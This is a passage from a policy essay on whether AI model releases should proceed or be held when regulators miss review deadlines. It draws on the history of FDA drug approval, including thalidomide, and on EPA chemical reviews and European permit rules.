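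Suppose that 5% of models are unsafe, and that overseers are attentive and object when they find a problem. They stay silent on 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. Out of 2,000 models, they would stay silent on 1,805 safe ones and 20 unsafe ones, so the chance that a model is unsafe when they stay silent is 20 in 1,825, or 1.1%. The table compares this case with two others in which silence is less reassuring, also using invented figures.

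| Reason for silence | Share of safe models that get no answer | Share of unsafe models that get no answer | Risk after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive overseers found nothing wrong | 95% | 20% | 1.1% |
| Overloaded overseers answer at random | Same as for unsafe models | Same as for safe models | 5% |
| Unsafe models take longer to review | 50% | 90% | 8.7% |

These risks can replace u in the cost inequality. If the harm is $50 billion, delay costs $200 million and a recall avoids 90% of the harm, holding is better when the risk exceeds about 3.8%. It would then make sense to proceed after silence from attentive overseers and to hold in the other two cases. If a recall avoids none of the harm, the threshold drops to 0.4%, and holding is better in all three cases.

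A developer that hears nothing usually cannot tell which row applies. If overseers are attentive half the time and too overloaded to answer anyone the other half, the risk after silence is 3.1%, nearly three times the risk with overseers who are always attentive.

The default also affects what an overseer's silence means. If releases proceed by default, a satisfied overseer can save effort by not replying, so silence will often follow a good result. If releases are held by default, a satisfied overseer has to sign off, so the remaining silence comes mostly from reviews that are unfinished or have run into problems. A regulator that has found silence a reliable signal under one default should therefore not expect it to mean the same under the other. A simple public log of whether each review had started and finished would make silence much easier to interpret.

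### When silence is not an accident

The discussion so far covers only overseers who fail to act because of chance or workload. But developers, politicians and overseers all know the default in advance, and each may be able to cause inaction when the default suits them.

Developers can submit more applications than a reviewer can process. The SANDBOX Act sets no limit on applications for waivers, and The American Prospect's *Ted Cruz Attempts to Exempt Big Tech From the Law* (2025) warns that companies' lawyers could file thousands, which depleted agencies would never get through. Refusing a waiver also takes more work than staying silent, because an agency has to write down the harms it expects and how likely they are.

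Flooding a reviewer with AI models is harder than flooding an agency with paperwork. Khan, in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, counts roughly five frontier laboratories. None of them can train a thousand frontier models in a year, but they can submit many variants and updates. If a developer submits fifteen in a review period and the reviewer can examine only five, ten go unanswered, and the developer may release all ten under a proceed-by-default rule.

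Under hold by default, a developer that floods the reviewer with submissions mostly delays its own models. But a company whose best model is already on sale might gain by slowing the queue its rivals are waiting in. Giving each developer its own queue, or limiting how many submissions it can have open, would make that harder.

If releases proceed by default, a government can weaken oversight without repealing the law that requires review. It can cut the reviewer's budget or leave the director's post empty, and releases will still go ahead.

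The US testing centre shows how weak a reviewer can become. Besides losing staff and directors, it had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to ABC News. Its officials were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about its independence (PBS News, 2026, *AP sources*). Its last head resigned in July, and nobody gave a reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). None of this proves that anyone set out to weaken the centre, but a centre in that state would miss deadlines whether or not anyone intended it.

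If deployment is held by default, cuts to testing hurt developers whose models are stuck in the queue. This gives them a strong reason to lobby for more testers, whom they can manage without if deployment proceeds by default. But opponents of AI could also turn a review into a ban by refusing to fund it. *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours serious consideration of an approval system for frontier AI, therefore recommends that governments lay the groundwork before applying one.

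Overseers can use a hold to block a model without giving reasons, whether they dislike the company, want a favour from it or fear blame. The US government's treatment of frontier models in June 2026 lends this worry some support. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the policy analyst Dean Ball called it a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, apparently not even the administration. He also complained, in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that officials imposed export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice. His move to OpenAI gives him an interest in the matter.

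Officials can also avoid giving reasons when deployment proceeds by default. An official who favours a company can let the review deadline pass and never have to defend the decision. Abuse of a hold is easier to notice, because a developer can see that its launch is stuck and complain, while the public may never learn that a model was released without review. The developer still needs a court or a senior official who can force an answer.

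### Lost benefits and rivals who do not wait

The cost of a hold, D, includes what users would have gained and what the developer would have earned. Ball argues that laboratories recover their costs in the few months before competitors catch up, so "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" (quoted in Willison 2026). The developer's loss is probably real, but it overstates society's loss because many customers will buy from someone else in the meantime. It also leaves out what users would have gained beyond the price they paid.

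A second reason not to rely on a developer's own estimate of the two errors is that, as Acemoglu and Lensman point out, companies bear only part of the damage their technology does to others. If the developer in the example had to pay for a tenth of the harm but bore the whole cost of delay, it would compare $100 million for harm with $196 million for delay and want to proceed. For society as a whole, holding would still be right if no recall were possible.

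Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most ambitious case that delay is very harmful. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a superintelligent AI might cure most of what kills them. If it raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would increase average remaining life expectancy even with a chance of human extinction as high as 97%, because (1 − 0.97) × 1,400 is 42 years.

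That figure depends on an extraordinary benefit and includes only people alive today. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and says that existential risks would be central if those generations were counted. When overseers miss a deadline for an ordinary model, the stakes of deploying or holding it would rarely be this high.

His more detailed results are more favorable to a hold than the headline number. He often finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then, once researchers have a finished system to test, pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He adds that testing is valuable only if decision-makers let the results change the launch date. A rule that releases the model when overseers miss a deadline, whatever the tests show, would keep the results from affecting that date.

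Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire, including by never ending. He compares this to someone who has resolved to swim but, at the edge of the cold water, keeps thinking "not today". He expects competition would probably prevent this, and is more concerned about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing. Under hold by default, officials would not even have to decide each day to wait, because the model stays undeployed until somebody acts.

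The case for a hold is also weaker if rivals do not wait. Suppose there is an 85% chance that a rival will soon cause the same harm with a similar model, whatever this developer does. If the model cannot be recalled, the hold prevents only 15% of the expected $1 billion in harm, or $150 million, and again costs more than it saves. The hold may even make things worse if, as Bostrom fears, the work moves to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states.

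A rule that covers every developer in a country removes the problem of competition among domestic rivals, but not with foreign ones. Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage at only a few months, so the length of a hold matters. Two extra weeks of testing would use up part of that lead, and an open-ended hold could use up all of it. Competition is therefore a better argument for limiting the length of holds than for abolishing them, unless a rival is so close behind that even two weeks matter.

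### Estimating the harm

H is the hardest of the four quantities to estimate, because regulators who cannot agree on what counts as severe harm are unlikely to agree on its cost. The testing and liability duties in OpenAI's blueprint both depend on the term "severe risk", which the blueprint never defines, according to the Institute for Security and Technology commentary. The commentary also notes that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and four years later still had no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report.

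It may be enough to know whether H is above or below a threshold. If 2% of unreviewed models are unsafe and a false hold costs $200 million, holding is better once H exceeds $9.8 billion without a recall, or $98 billion with a recall that avoids 90% of the harm. People who disagree widely about the worst case may still agree on whether it exceeds $9.8 billion.

Rare disasters can dominate an average, though. Suppose that 99 out of 100 unsafe releases do $1 billion of harm each and the other does $5 trillion, and that a recall avoids 90% of the harm in the ordinary cases and none in the disaster. The average harm is about $51 billion, nearly all of it from the disaster. An overseer who counted every release equally would set ρ at about 0.9 and let the release proceed. But recalls avoid less than 2% of the total dollar harm, so holding is better by roughly $800 million.

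## Drug approval: from silence as consent to required approval

The United States has applied both defaults to new medicines. Between 1938 and 1962, a company could start selling a new medicine if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not act within 60 days. Since 1962, companies have had to wait for FDA approval, although the first trials in people may still begin if the agency does not respond.

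### Sixty days under the 1938 Act

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Congress, 1938) barred companies from shipping a new drug across state lines until an application for it had taken effect. The application had to include full reports of the company's safety tests, along with the drug's composition, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless officials postponed that date in writing, and they could postpone it to no later than the 180th day.

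Officials could also refuse an application, but only after notifying the company and offering it a hearing, and they had to issue the order before the application took effect. The Act let them refuse if the tests were inadequate or if they had too little information to judge whether the drug was safe, even without proof that it was dangerous. The company therefore had to show that its drug was safe, but if the FDA did not issue an order in time, the application took effect despite any doubts a reviewer had.

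The agency had few people to do that work. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who joined in August 1960, recalled in an account published by the FDA that about a dozen medical officers reviewed new drugs, several of them half-time. On the fifty-ninth day of every application, somebody checked that the company had received a letter if there was any cause for concern. The staff feared that a colleague would be "asleep at the switch" and a drug would go on sale unreviewed, which Kelsey understood had happened once.

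### How Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market

Kelsey's supervisors assigned her the thalidomide application in September 1960 because she was new and they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. The German firm Chemie Grünenthal had sold the drug for about three years, and doctors often prescribed it for morning sickness, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). The American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, wanted it in pharmacies by Christmas, when sedatives sold best.

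Three people reviewed the application, and any one of them could have held it up alone. Kelsey read the clinical studies, Lee Geismar the chemistry and Jiro Oyama the animal tests. They worked in separate departments, but all three found gaps and judged the application "incomplete in many respects", according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Many of the roughly thirty doctors' reports read more like testimonials than studies. Oyama suspected that animals tolerated huge doses only because they absorbed so little of the drug.

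None of them had evidence that thalidomide was harmful. The FDA could legally have refused the application without it, but that would have required notice and a hearing. It could have postponed the effective date, but only until about March 1961. Kelsey asked for advice from Barbara Moulton, who had testified to the Senate about the FDA's failings, and Moulton pointed out that Kelsey could instead declare the application incomplete, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*

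On 10 November 1960, just as the 60 days ran out, Kelsey sent the company a letter that listed the application's deficiencies and neither approved nor refused the drug. Once the company supplied more material, the FDA had another 60 days. John Swann, an FDA historian, told WTOP that the 60-day period restarted several times because Kelsey kept asking for evidence.

The manoeuvre could have turned a 60-day review into an endless one, and the staff had an informal rule against abusing it. A reviewer had to name specific faults, and Kelsey thought it would not have been "sporting" to set an application aside and declare it incomplete on the last day. But this restraint was a professional courtesy, and the company had no clear way to enforce it.

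The extra time mattered because new information arrived. In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor whose patients had developed numbness and pain in their hands and feet after long use of thalidomide. The issue was dated 31 December, seven weeks after the first deadline, and a postal strike had delayed her copy. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had telephoned repeatedly in February 1961 without mentioning the letter. When Kelsey asked him about it, he admitted he had seen it.

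Because a few months of thalidomide could damage an adult's nerves, she next asked what up to nine months of it might do to a fetus. Merrell offered to print a warning on the label but would not run a study. In September 1961 it brought its own clinical investigators to a meeting with the FDA to argue for the drug. They stopped criticizing the agency when somebody asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, because there were no data.

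On 30 November 1961 Murray called the FDA to say that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide, which doctors there had linked to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Merrell withdrew its application the following March. If Kelsey had let the first deadline pass, Americans could have bought the drug for a year before Murray's call.

Under the old rule, the drug never went on sale only because the reviewers wrote a new objection before each deadline. Murray complained to Kelsey's superiors in January 1961 and asked for a different reviewer. Had they agreed, or had she been ill in the second week of November, the law would have favoured Merrell. Under a hold by default, the same reviewers could have kept the drug off the market by leaving the file unsigned.

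The case also complicates the argument for holding. Kelsey learned of the nerve damage, and later of the birth defects, because other countries had released the drug. Gans argues that some harms appear only in use, and American families benefited from what large-scale use in Germany and Britain revealed. A country that holds back an AI model can likewise learn from countries that use it, but if every country holds it back, somebody has to find the danger by testing.

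Learning from other countries also depends on knowing who has been exposed. A German researcher, H. Weicker, wrote to American medical centres asking whether they had seen similar deformities, and only one, in Cincinnati, had. This was strong evidence that thalidomide was the cause, since Merrell was based in Cincinnati and one of its investigators had delivered deformed babies. But Weicker mistakenly believed the drug was on sale throughout the United States, so a single cluster seemed to suggest that it was not the cause. If he had known where the drug had gone, he might have made the connection sooner.

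### The thousand doctors

The FDA had stopped Merrell from selling thalidomide, but the company had already given it to doctors for testing. Before 1962 a company could do this with an unapproved drug without first showing the FDA that the testing was safe. Merrell had named thirty or forty of these doctors to the FDA. After Merrell withdrew its application, the FDA asked for a full list and received more than 1,000 names. Merrell's sales staff had told many of the doctors that approval was close and that they didn't need to keep careful records.

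FDA inspectors then had to visit the doctors one by one to collect the remaining pills and ask about pregnant patients. Kelsey recalled about seventeen affected children in the United States. The mothers of roughly half had taken pills from the American trials, and the others had obtained the drug overseas. She thought the true number was higher, because nobody had counted miscarriages and stillbirths.

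The hold applied only to general sale, while supposedly limited distribution to investigators grew without the regulator's knowledge. In December 1961, Merrell sent its first warning only to the investigators it had listed, and the rest did not hear from the company until 1962. An AI law that requires approval for general access but not for previews or internal use would have the same gap.

### What Congress changed in 1962

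Congress had argued about drug reform for five or six years. Once newspapers reported Kelsey's story, the resistance collapsed and the amendments passed almost immediately. The U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) prohibit shipping a new drug between states unless the government has approved an application for it.

The amendments kept a deadline for reviewing applications. Within 180 days of filing, or longer if the company agrees, officials must either approve the application or offer the company a hearing on whether to approve it. If the company accepts, the hearing must begin within 90 days after the period for requesting one ends, unless both sides agree otherwise. Congress did not add a clause for officials who miss these dates, but a drug cannot be sold without approval, so if officials are late, the drug stays off the market.

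Under the 1938 Act, a slow review exposed patients to an untested drug, whereas under the 1962 amendments it costs the company sales and keeps a useful drug from patients. Congress treated applications that had already taken effect under the old rule as approved, so those drugs did not need new applications.

The amendments also made mistaken approvals easier to undo. Under the 1938 Act, officials had to give notice and offer a hearing before taking a drug off the market, which Kelsey called a tedious procedure and a reason to settle every doubt before approval. Since 1962, the responsible cabinet secretary has been able to suspend an approval immediately if a drug poses an imminent hazard, with an expedited hearing afterwards. Congress barred the secretary from delegating this power but allowed an acting secretary to use it in the secretary's absence, so approvals can still be suspended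 in an emergency when the office is empty. Few of the AI proposals have a similar provision.

### Why first trials may begin without an answer

The 1962 law and regulations issued the following year required companies to send the FDA their evidence before giving a new drug to people. Yet trials can begin if the agency doesn't act, much as sales could before the 1962 law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), a trial application takes effect 30 days after the agency receives it unless officials impose a clinical hold, an order that stops the trial from starting or continuing.

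One reason for the different default is scale. The first phase of trials usually involves 20 to 80 people under close observation, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987). Later phases include several hundred people and then up to several thousand. A dangerous drug can hurt far fewer people in a first trial than when every pharmacy sells it, and the researchers know who the trial participants are.

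People can die even in a small trial. Two volunteers died in a comparison of morphine-like drugs at a university department in South Dakota that Kelsey's husband later took over. The senior investigator was in hospital, and a young assistant had gone ahead without him. The deaths were irreversible, but the small number of subjects limited the harm, and the researchers stopped injecting when the third volunteer began to react.

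The other reason is that a company asks for a trial to gather evidence, whereas it asks to sell a drug because it thinks it already has enough. In *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1987), the FDA explained that it would review first-phase studies only for the safety of the subjects, so as not to impede early innovation. It accepted that a few badly designed studies would go ahead as a result. The agency also reviews the design of later-phase studies, but it may order a hold because of the design only if the study clearly cannot meet its aims.

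Companies wanted more protection against clinical holds. One asked for 48 hours' notice of safety holds, and another wanted most other holds to wait until the company had exhausted its appeals. The FDA refused both requests. It argued that it had to be able to stop studies quickly and informally because its reviewers had only 30 days to assess a study, and companies could change it once it was running without telling them in advance. The FDA did agree to explain every hold in writing within 30 days.

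The same reasoning applies to any rule that lets releases proceed by default. If overseers have to win an argument before they can stop a release, a short review period leaves them with almost no power. Anthropic's option of making an agency go to court for every remedy would have this weakness, except in the emergencies where it allows temporary restrictions.

Advarra's *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities* explains that even if the FDA raises no objection, a trial also needs active approval from an institutional review board, a committee that protects research subjects. So if the FDA is too overloaded to respond, someone has still reviewed and approved the study before it begins.

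The default changes again when subjects cannot consent, as in some research on emergency patients. The FDA still has 30 days to answer, but the trial may not start until the agency authorises it in writing. Silence is acceptable in ordinary trials partly because each subject has been told that the drug is experimental and can decline. People harmed by somebody else's use of an AI model have had no such choice, which is a reason for a hold even for a fairly small release.

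| Step | Review clock | If the FDA does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sale, 1938 Act | 60 days, or up to 180 if officials postponed the date | The drug may go on sale |
| Sale, 1962 amendments | 180 days, or longer by agreement | The drug waits |
| Trial with subjects' consent | 30 days | The trial may start if an ethics board has approved it |
| Trial under an exception from consent | 30 days | The trial waits for written authorisation |
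| Charging subjects for a trial drug | None stated | The company may not charge |

### Deadlines without automatic approval

Drug reviews took an average of 33 months in 1991, despite the 180-day deadline set in 1962, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, which drew on a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. A hold by default can therefore leave products waiting for years even when the law sets a deadline. Some of the 33 months may have come from extensions to which companies agreed, so the average does not show how often officials broke the law.

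Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that help fund reviews. In return, the FDA agreed to act on 90% of applications within 12 months or risk losing funding (Harvard Gazette, 2008). By 2008 the target was ten months for ordinary drugs and six for priority ones. The FDA can meet the target by refusing a drug as well as by approving it. Congress did not bring back approval through silence, so if the FDA misses the date, the drug stays off the market.

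By 2001 the average review had fallen to 19 months. The fees and the targets began together, so it is unclear from the figures which did more to shorten reviews. Still, the drop suggests that a government can cut much of the delay without changing the default. An AI law could hold deployment by default while charging developers fees and setting a public target for the evaluator, which would give the evaluator both the means and a motive to finish its reviews.

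Targets also have a drawback. In a paper published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before its deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They found that approvals bunched up just before the deadline, and that these drugs were more likely to run into safety problems later. One of them was the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

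Drugs approved just before the deadline may have done worse because their reviews were rushed, or because difficult drugs take longer to review and were riskier from the start. Haste is the more likely explanation, because the researchers found that drugs that missed the deadline did better than those approved just in time. If difficulty were the cause, the drugs that missed the deadline should have done worst. The comparison does not prove that haste was the cause, since drugs that miss a deadline could differ in other ways, such as how many patients take them.

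The FDA disputed the data and quickly released its own figures, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. The agency's figures showed a slightly higher withdrawal rate for drugs approved close to the deadline than for others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers rechecked their numbers and stood by their findings. Drugs approved close to the deadline did worse in both sets of figures, and because withdrawals are so rare, the lack of significance is weak evidence that there is no real difference. If the FDA withdrew three of 100 rushed drugs and one of 100 others, the rushed drugs' withdrawal rate would be three times as high, but chance could easily produce such a difference.

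Janet Woodcock, then the agency's head of drugs, replied that the FDA would not approve a drug that was not ready and could always refuse one. She was right about the law, since a reviewer who missed a deadline in 2008 hurt only a performance record and could still stop the drug, unlike a reviewer in 1960. Carpenter's evidence suggests that pressure to meet deadlines can still affect decisions. He recommended more flexible deadlines and steadier growth in the FDA's resources.

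For AI, this is a reason not to judge an evaluator mainly by its speed, even where models are held by default. An evaluator in a hurry may approve a model before finishing its tests, which is harder to spot afterwards than a missed deadline because the file looks complete. A published record of which tests the evaluator finished before it signed would help others distinguish hurried approvals from careful ones.

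### What required approval cost

In the best-known criticism of the 1962 amendments, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that they had sharply reduced the number of new drugs reaching patients. Others complained of a "drug lag", in which Europeans received useful medicines years before Americans did. Patients who died waiting for a drug that would have saved them were harmed by the rule, just as thalidomide's victims were harmed by the opposite one. Peltzman's critics answered that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that many of the missing drugs may have had little value.

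Even if Peltzman was right about the amendments, his result is weak evidence about the effect of the default, because Congress changed several things at once. Companies now had to use well-controlled studies to prove that a drug worked, not just that it was safe, and had to meet new rules before starting trials. Any of these requirements could have kept drugs off the market even if silence had still counted as approval.

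Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, give a reason to think that the testing mattered more than the default. They argue that the main cost of this kind of regulation comes from the experiments a company must run beforehand rather than the agency's decision. As long as the law requires those experiments, a company pays for them under either default. Holding a drug until the agency approves it adds a wait after the experiments, and the user-fee law shortened reviews without giving up the hold.

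Competition between countries does not always weaken regulation. European drug regulators long accepted weaker experiments than American regulators did, and summaries in place of full data. Carpenter and Ezell report that Europe then moved towards the American standard, and that many observers now think Europe is the stricter of the two. However, drug companies wanted access to the large American market, and a country without such a market could not count on others following if it imposed a hold on AI models.

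### What an AI approval rule could copy

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go further. Because companies need the regulator's permission, the regulator can insist on how they test. A company with more products on the way also has reason to stay on good terms with the people who will review them. Frontier AI developers release new models every few months, so this incentive should be at least as strong for them.

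Drug approval is also harder to transfer to AI because a molecule stays the same after the FDA approves it. Developers and their customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and either may make it more dangerous. A hold by default therefore needs a rule about which changes require new approval. Requiring it for every change would stop ordinary maintenance whenever the evaluator is busy, but if no change required it, a developer could get a harmless version approved and then make it dangerous.

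Drug reviewers also know most of what can go wrong. They have measured liver damage for decades, for example, and trials with thousands of patients let them estimate how often it occurs. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anybody can yet assign probabilities to the worst outcomes, or even list them all. Testers who attack a model to find its flaws tend to try what they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not imagine a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in use.

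This weakens the tactic that worked in 1960. Kelsey could call the application incomplete because she knew which studies it should contain, and she could ask specifically for the missing pregnancy data. An AI evaluator with a vague sense that something is wrong may not be able to name the missing test. The evaluator then has no specific objection to file if deployment proceeds by default, and the developer has no way to end the hold if deployment is held by default.

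Regulators also can't hold a product unless they know it exists. They can see drug development because trials involve hospitals, ethics boards and registered compounds. Banks are even more visible. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in US government agencies in 2022. AI developers have no comparable supervision. Regulators could identify who is building the largest models through the data centres that train them, but that will work less well if training gets cheaper.

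An unreleased AI model can do more harm than a drug kept off the market, because the model can be stolen and its developer may be using it internally. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some approvals should come before a large training run instead of before release. This would prevent models from being used before approval, as thalidomide was when Merrell supplied it to a thousand doctors, but officials would have to judge a model that nobody has been able to test.

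The usual compromise is to release a product first and finish the tests later, but this has a poor record in medicine. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, for which companies had made 85 commitments to do further research. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of them. If a law allows an AI model to be released when its evaluator misses a deadline, a promise to complete the evaluation afterwards needs a penalty for breaking it, such as the loss of permission to keep offering the model.

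AI software can be subject to approval. The FDA had cleared more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, a figure that *Certified Safe* cites. Reviewers can measure those devices against a defined medical purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier models may not exist yet, but that governments could create them by starting with lighter rules and learning from them. American drug law developed this way. A 1906 act let officials remove bad drugs already on sale, the 1938 Act added a review before sale, and the 1962 amendments made approval compulsory. Crises helped bring about both later laws. They acknowledge that following the same path for AI is difficult because a society might not recover if the most severe risks materialised.

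## Deemed approval of chemicals, permits and robotaxis

American chemicals law made the same switch as drug law about half a century later. The effects of the switch are easier to trace for chemicals because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes counts of how its reviews end.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before making or importing a new chemical. It could start after the 90 days unless EPA had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. EPA made a risk determination on only about 20% of submissions, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. It dropped the rest from further review, which left companies free to sell those chemicals.

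Michal Ilana Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, told a Senate committee that staff had sometimes taken a quick look and felt confident, while at other times the 90-day review period ended before they knew enough to judge (Freedhoff, 2026, *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff*). Chemicals of both kinds reached the market in the same way, so buyers could infer little about a chemical's safety from EPA's inaction.

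Since 2016 EPA has had to reach one of five determinations on every notice before manufacture may begin, as EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) explains. It has 90 days, or up to 180 with an extension. If EPA misses the deadline, it must still make a decision and usually refund the company's fee, but the company can't begin manufacture until EPA decides.

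Restrictions became much more common. By September 2004, about 10% of roughly 32,000 notices had led to restrictions, extra testing or withdrawal by a company facing regulation, according to EPA's *Summary of Accomplishments*. Of the 2,267 notices that EPA finished between June 2016 and April 2025, 45% ended in restrictions or a block, and companies withdrew another 21%. Some of those withdrawals may have been unrelated to regulation, but the increase is large even without them.

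The new default does not fully explain this, because Congress also changed what officials must do when they are unsure. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF, 2017) points out that the amended law requires an order with conditions whenever EPA lacks the information to evaluate a chemical. Outcomes have also varied widely under the same default. EPA cleared without restrictions 66% of the notices it finished in fiscal 2019, but only 14% in fiscal 2023. A hold by default ensures that somebody decides, but the strictness of the decision depends on who is in charge and how they read the law.

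Industry thinks EPA misreads the law. Richard Engler, a former EPA official speaking for a coalition of chemical innovators, told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that EPA restricts every chemical unless its hazard to both health and the environment is low, even when people will hardly ever be exposed to it (*A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft*, 2026). He compared this to making every swimmer use a shark cage because sharks live in the ocean. If he is right, requiring EPA to decide, instead of treating its silence as approval, has led it to impose many needless conditions.

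### Stopping the clock by consent

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found in its audit *EPA Chemical Reviews* that from 2017 to 2022 EPA typically finished fewer than 10% of its full reviews within 90 days. Depending on the year, between 53% and 90% took more than 180 days. One in ten notices that companies submitted in 2018 was still under review in May 2022.

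EPA nevertheless considers that it has missed almost none of these deadlines. Its regulations let a company voluntarily suspend the review period, and the agency obtains a suspension in nearly every case that runs long. Officials searched six years of records for late decisions without a suspension and found 22, which they attributed to data entry errors. Twenty of the 22 were late by a week or less.

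Companies have been suspending reviews this way from the start. EPA (2016) reported that every company with an interim determination asked for a suspension at the new law's first 90-day deadline. They had little to gain by insisting on the deadline, since the chemical could not go on sale without a decision. A decision on an unfinished file would probably also have brought restrictions, because the law requires an order when information is insufficient.

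Companies were already suspending the clock before the hold existed, however. When the law changed in June 2016, they had done so for about 200 chemicals for which EPA planned an order or wanted more information. Under the old rule they could have waited for day 90 and hoped that EPA would not act in time, but they risked an order on worse terms than they could negotiate. Kelsey gained time to review thalidomide by restarting the clock against the company's wishes, whereas EPA has gained time by agreement under both defaults.

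These suspensions make the legal deadline nearly meaningless. The law also lets EPA formally extend the deadline, but EPA must publish its reasons and companies can challenge the extension in court. As of GAO's audit, EPA had used this extension only once since 2016, after a government shutdown. The refund for late decisions rarely applies, because suspended time does not count toward the deadline. SOCMA, a trade group for specialty chemical makers, asked in its *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2023) for refunds whenever EPA requests a suspension for reasons other than legitimate science. EPA's 2024 rule instead made suspensions easier to get by allowing e-mail requests for up to 30 days.

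An AI developer that depends on one evaluator for every future release would find it just as hard to refuse such a request. A law could limit the damage by requiring the evaluator to publish the total days since submission and the reason for each pause. Counting from submission matters because GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) reports that EPA's 90 days begin only when the agency accepts a notice as complete.

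### A growing queue and fewer applicants

Congress gave EPA about five times as many determinations to make, but the agency's budget for this work stayed roughly level for six years. EPA estimated in 2022 that its new chemicals programme had half the resources it needed. That June, the division had two human health assessors. Officials told GAO that a shortage of staff and expertise was the main reason for late reviews.

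Reviews remain slow. On 28 May 2026, 416 of the 453 new chemicals under review had waited more than 90 days and 307 more than a year, according to the American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026). The council represents chemical companies and wants faster approvals, but EPA's own figures also show a long queue, with 427 notices pending in April 2025. A broader count of submissions fell only from 584 in January 2026 to 571 in June, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). According to Freedhoff, the staff who administer the law had shrunk by about 40, from roughly 360, since the end of the Biden administration.

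Companies also submit fewer chemicals for review. Valid notices fell from 450 in fiscal 2017 to 192 in fiscal 2024, which the American Chemistry Council links to uncertainty about review times. The number fell by more than half between fiscal 2018 and fiscal 2019. EPA completed a new fee rule in October 2018, the first month of fiscal 2019, so higher fees may explain part of the drop.

Delays in reviewing new chemicals favor those already on the market. Of 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed, 16 reported delays, and six said the process gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. The sample was too small to represent the industry. Still, when a new chemical is safer than the one it would replace, a hold prolongs exposure to the older product. A hold on a new AI model could do similar harm if it kept customers using a predecessor with weaker safeguards.

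An environmental group told GAO's auditors that speed was the wrong measure because Congress wanted thorough reviews. It also said companies could help by sending complete information at the start. Missing or late information does often force EPA to redo its risk assessments, which can add months to a review.

Congress spent much of 2026 discussing fixes to the review process. A draft bill from the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2026) would cap voluntary suspensions at 180 days and require the head of EPA to personally explain each missed deadline in writing. With hundreds of reviews late, this would be embarrassing and take considerable work. But the draft keeps the hold, so a chemical would still stay off the market until EPA reviewed it, even after a missed deadline.

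The Senate's draft caused an argument about what the default would be. It bars EPA from requesting an extension to make up for its own delays, and Freedhoff warned that it leaves unclear whether a chemical could go on sale after the deadline. Bergeson & Campbell, the law firm where Engler works, disagrees in *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026), because it sees no such route to market outside a special pathway for limited uses. A sentence stating what happens after the deadline would have prevented the dispute.

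EPA's authority to charge the fees that help fund reviews was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Six weeks later, according to *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (Aidala, 2026), Congress could still renew it before the session ended, but larger changes looked unlikely. If applications are held until EPA acts, losing this funding makes the queue longer.

### Permits and their exceptions

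Authorities that license shops, hotels and building work handle far more applications than EPA, and legislators have been more willing to treat their silence as approval. The EU's 2006 Services Directive makes this the normal rule for permits to provide services. Authorities must set a review period and publish it in advance. They may extend it once if the case is complex, provided they give reasons before the original period ends. If they don't respond in time, the applicant gets the permit.

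The directive lets member states choose a different rule where an overriding public interest, including the interests of third parties, justifies it. National laws contain many such exceptions. France reversed its traditional rule in 2013, so two months of silence now generally means acceptance instead of refusal. But the French statute excludes most requests for money and cases involving national security or public order. It also allows the government to exempt further procedures by decree, even for reasons of "good administration", and long lists of exemptions followed.

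Spain's general law on administrative procedure also treats silence as consent, but it excludes activities that may harm the environment and requests for rights over public property. Legislators in both countries made exceptions to the rule, keeping a hold where a mistake would be damaging or hard to reverse.

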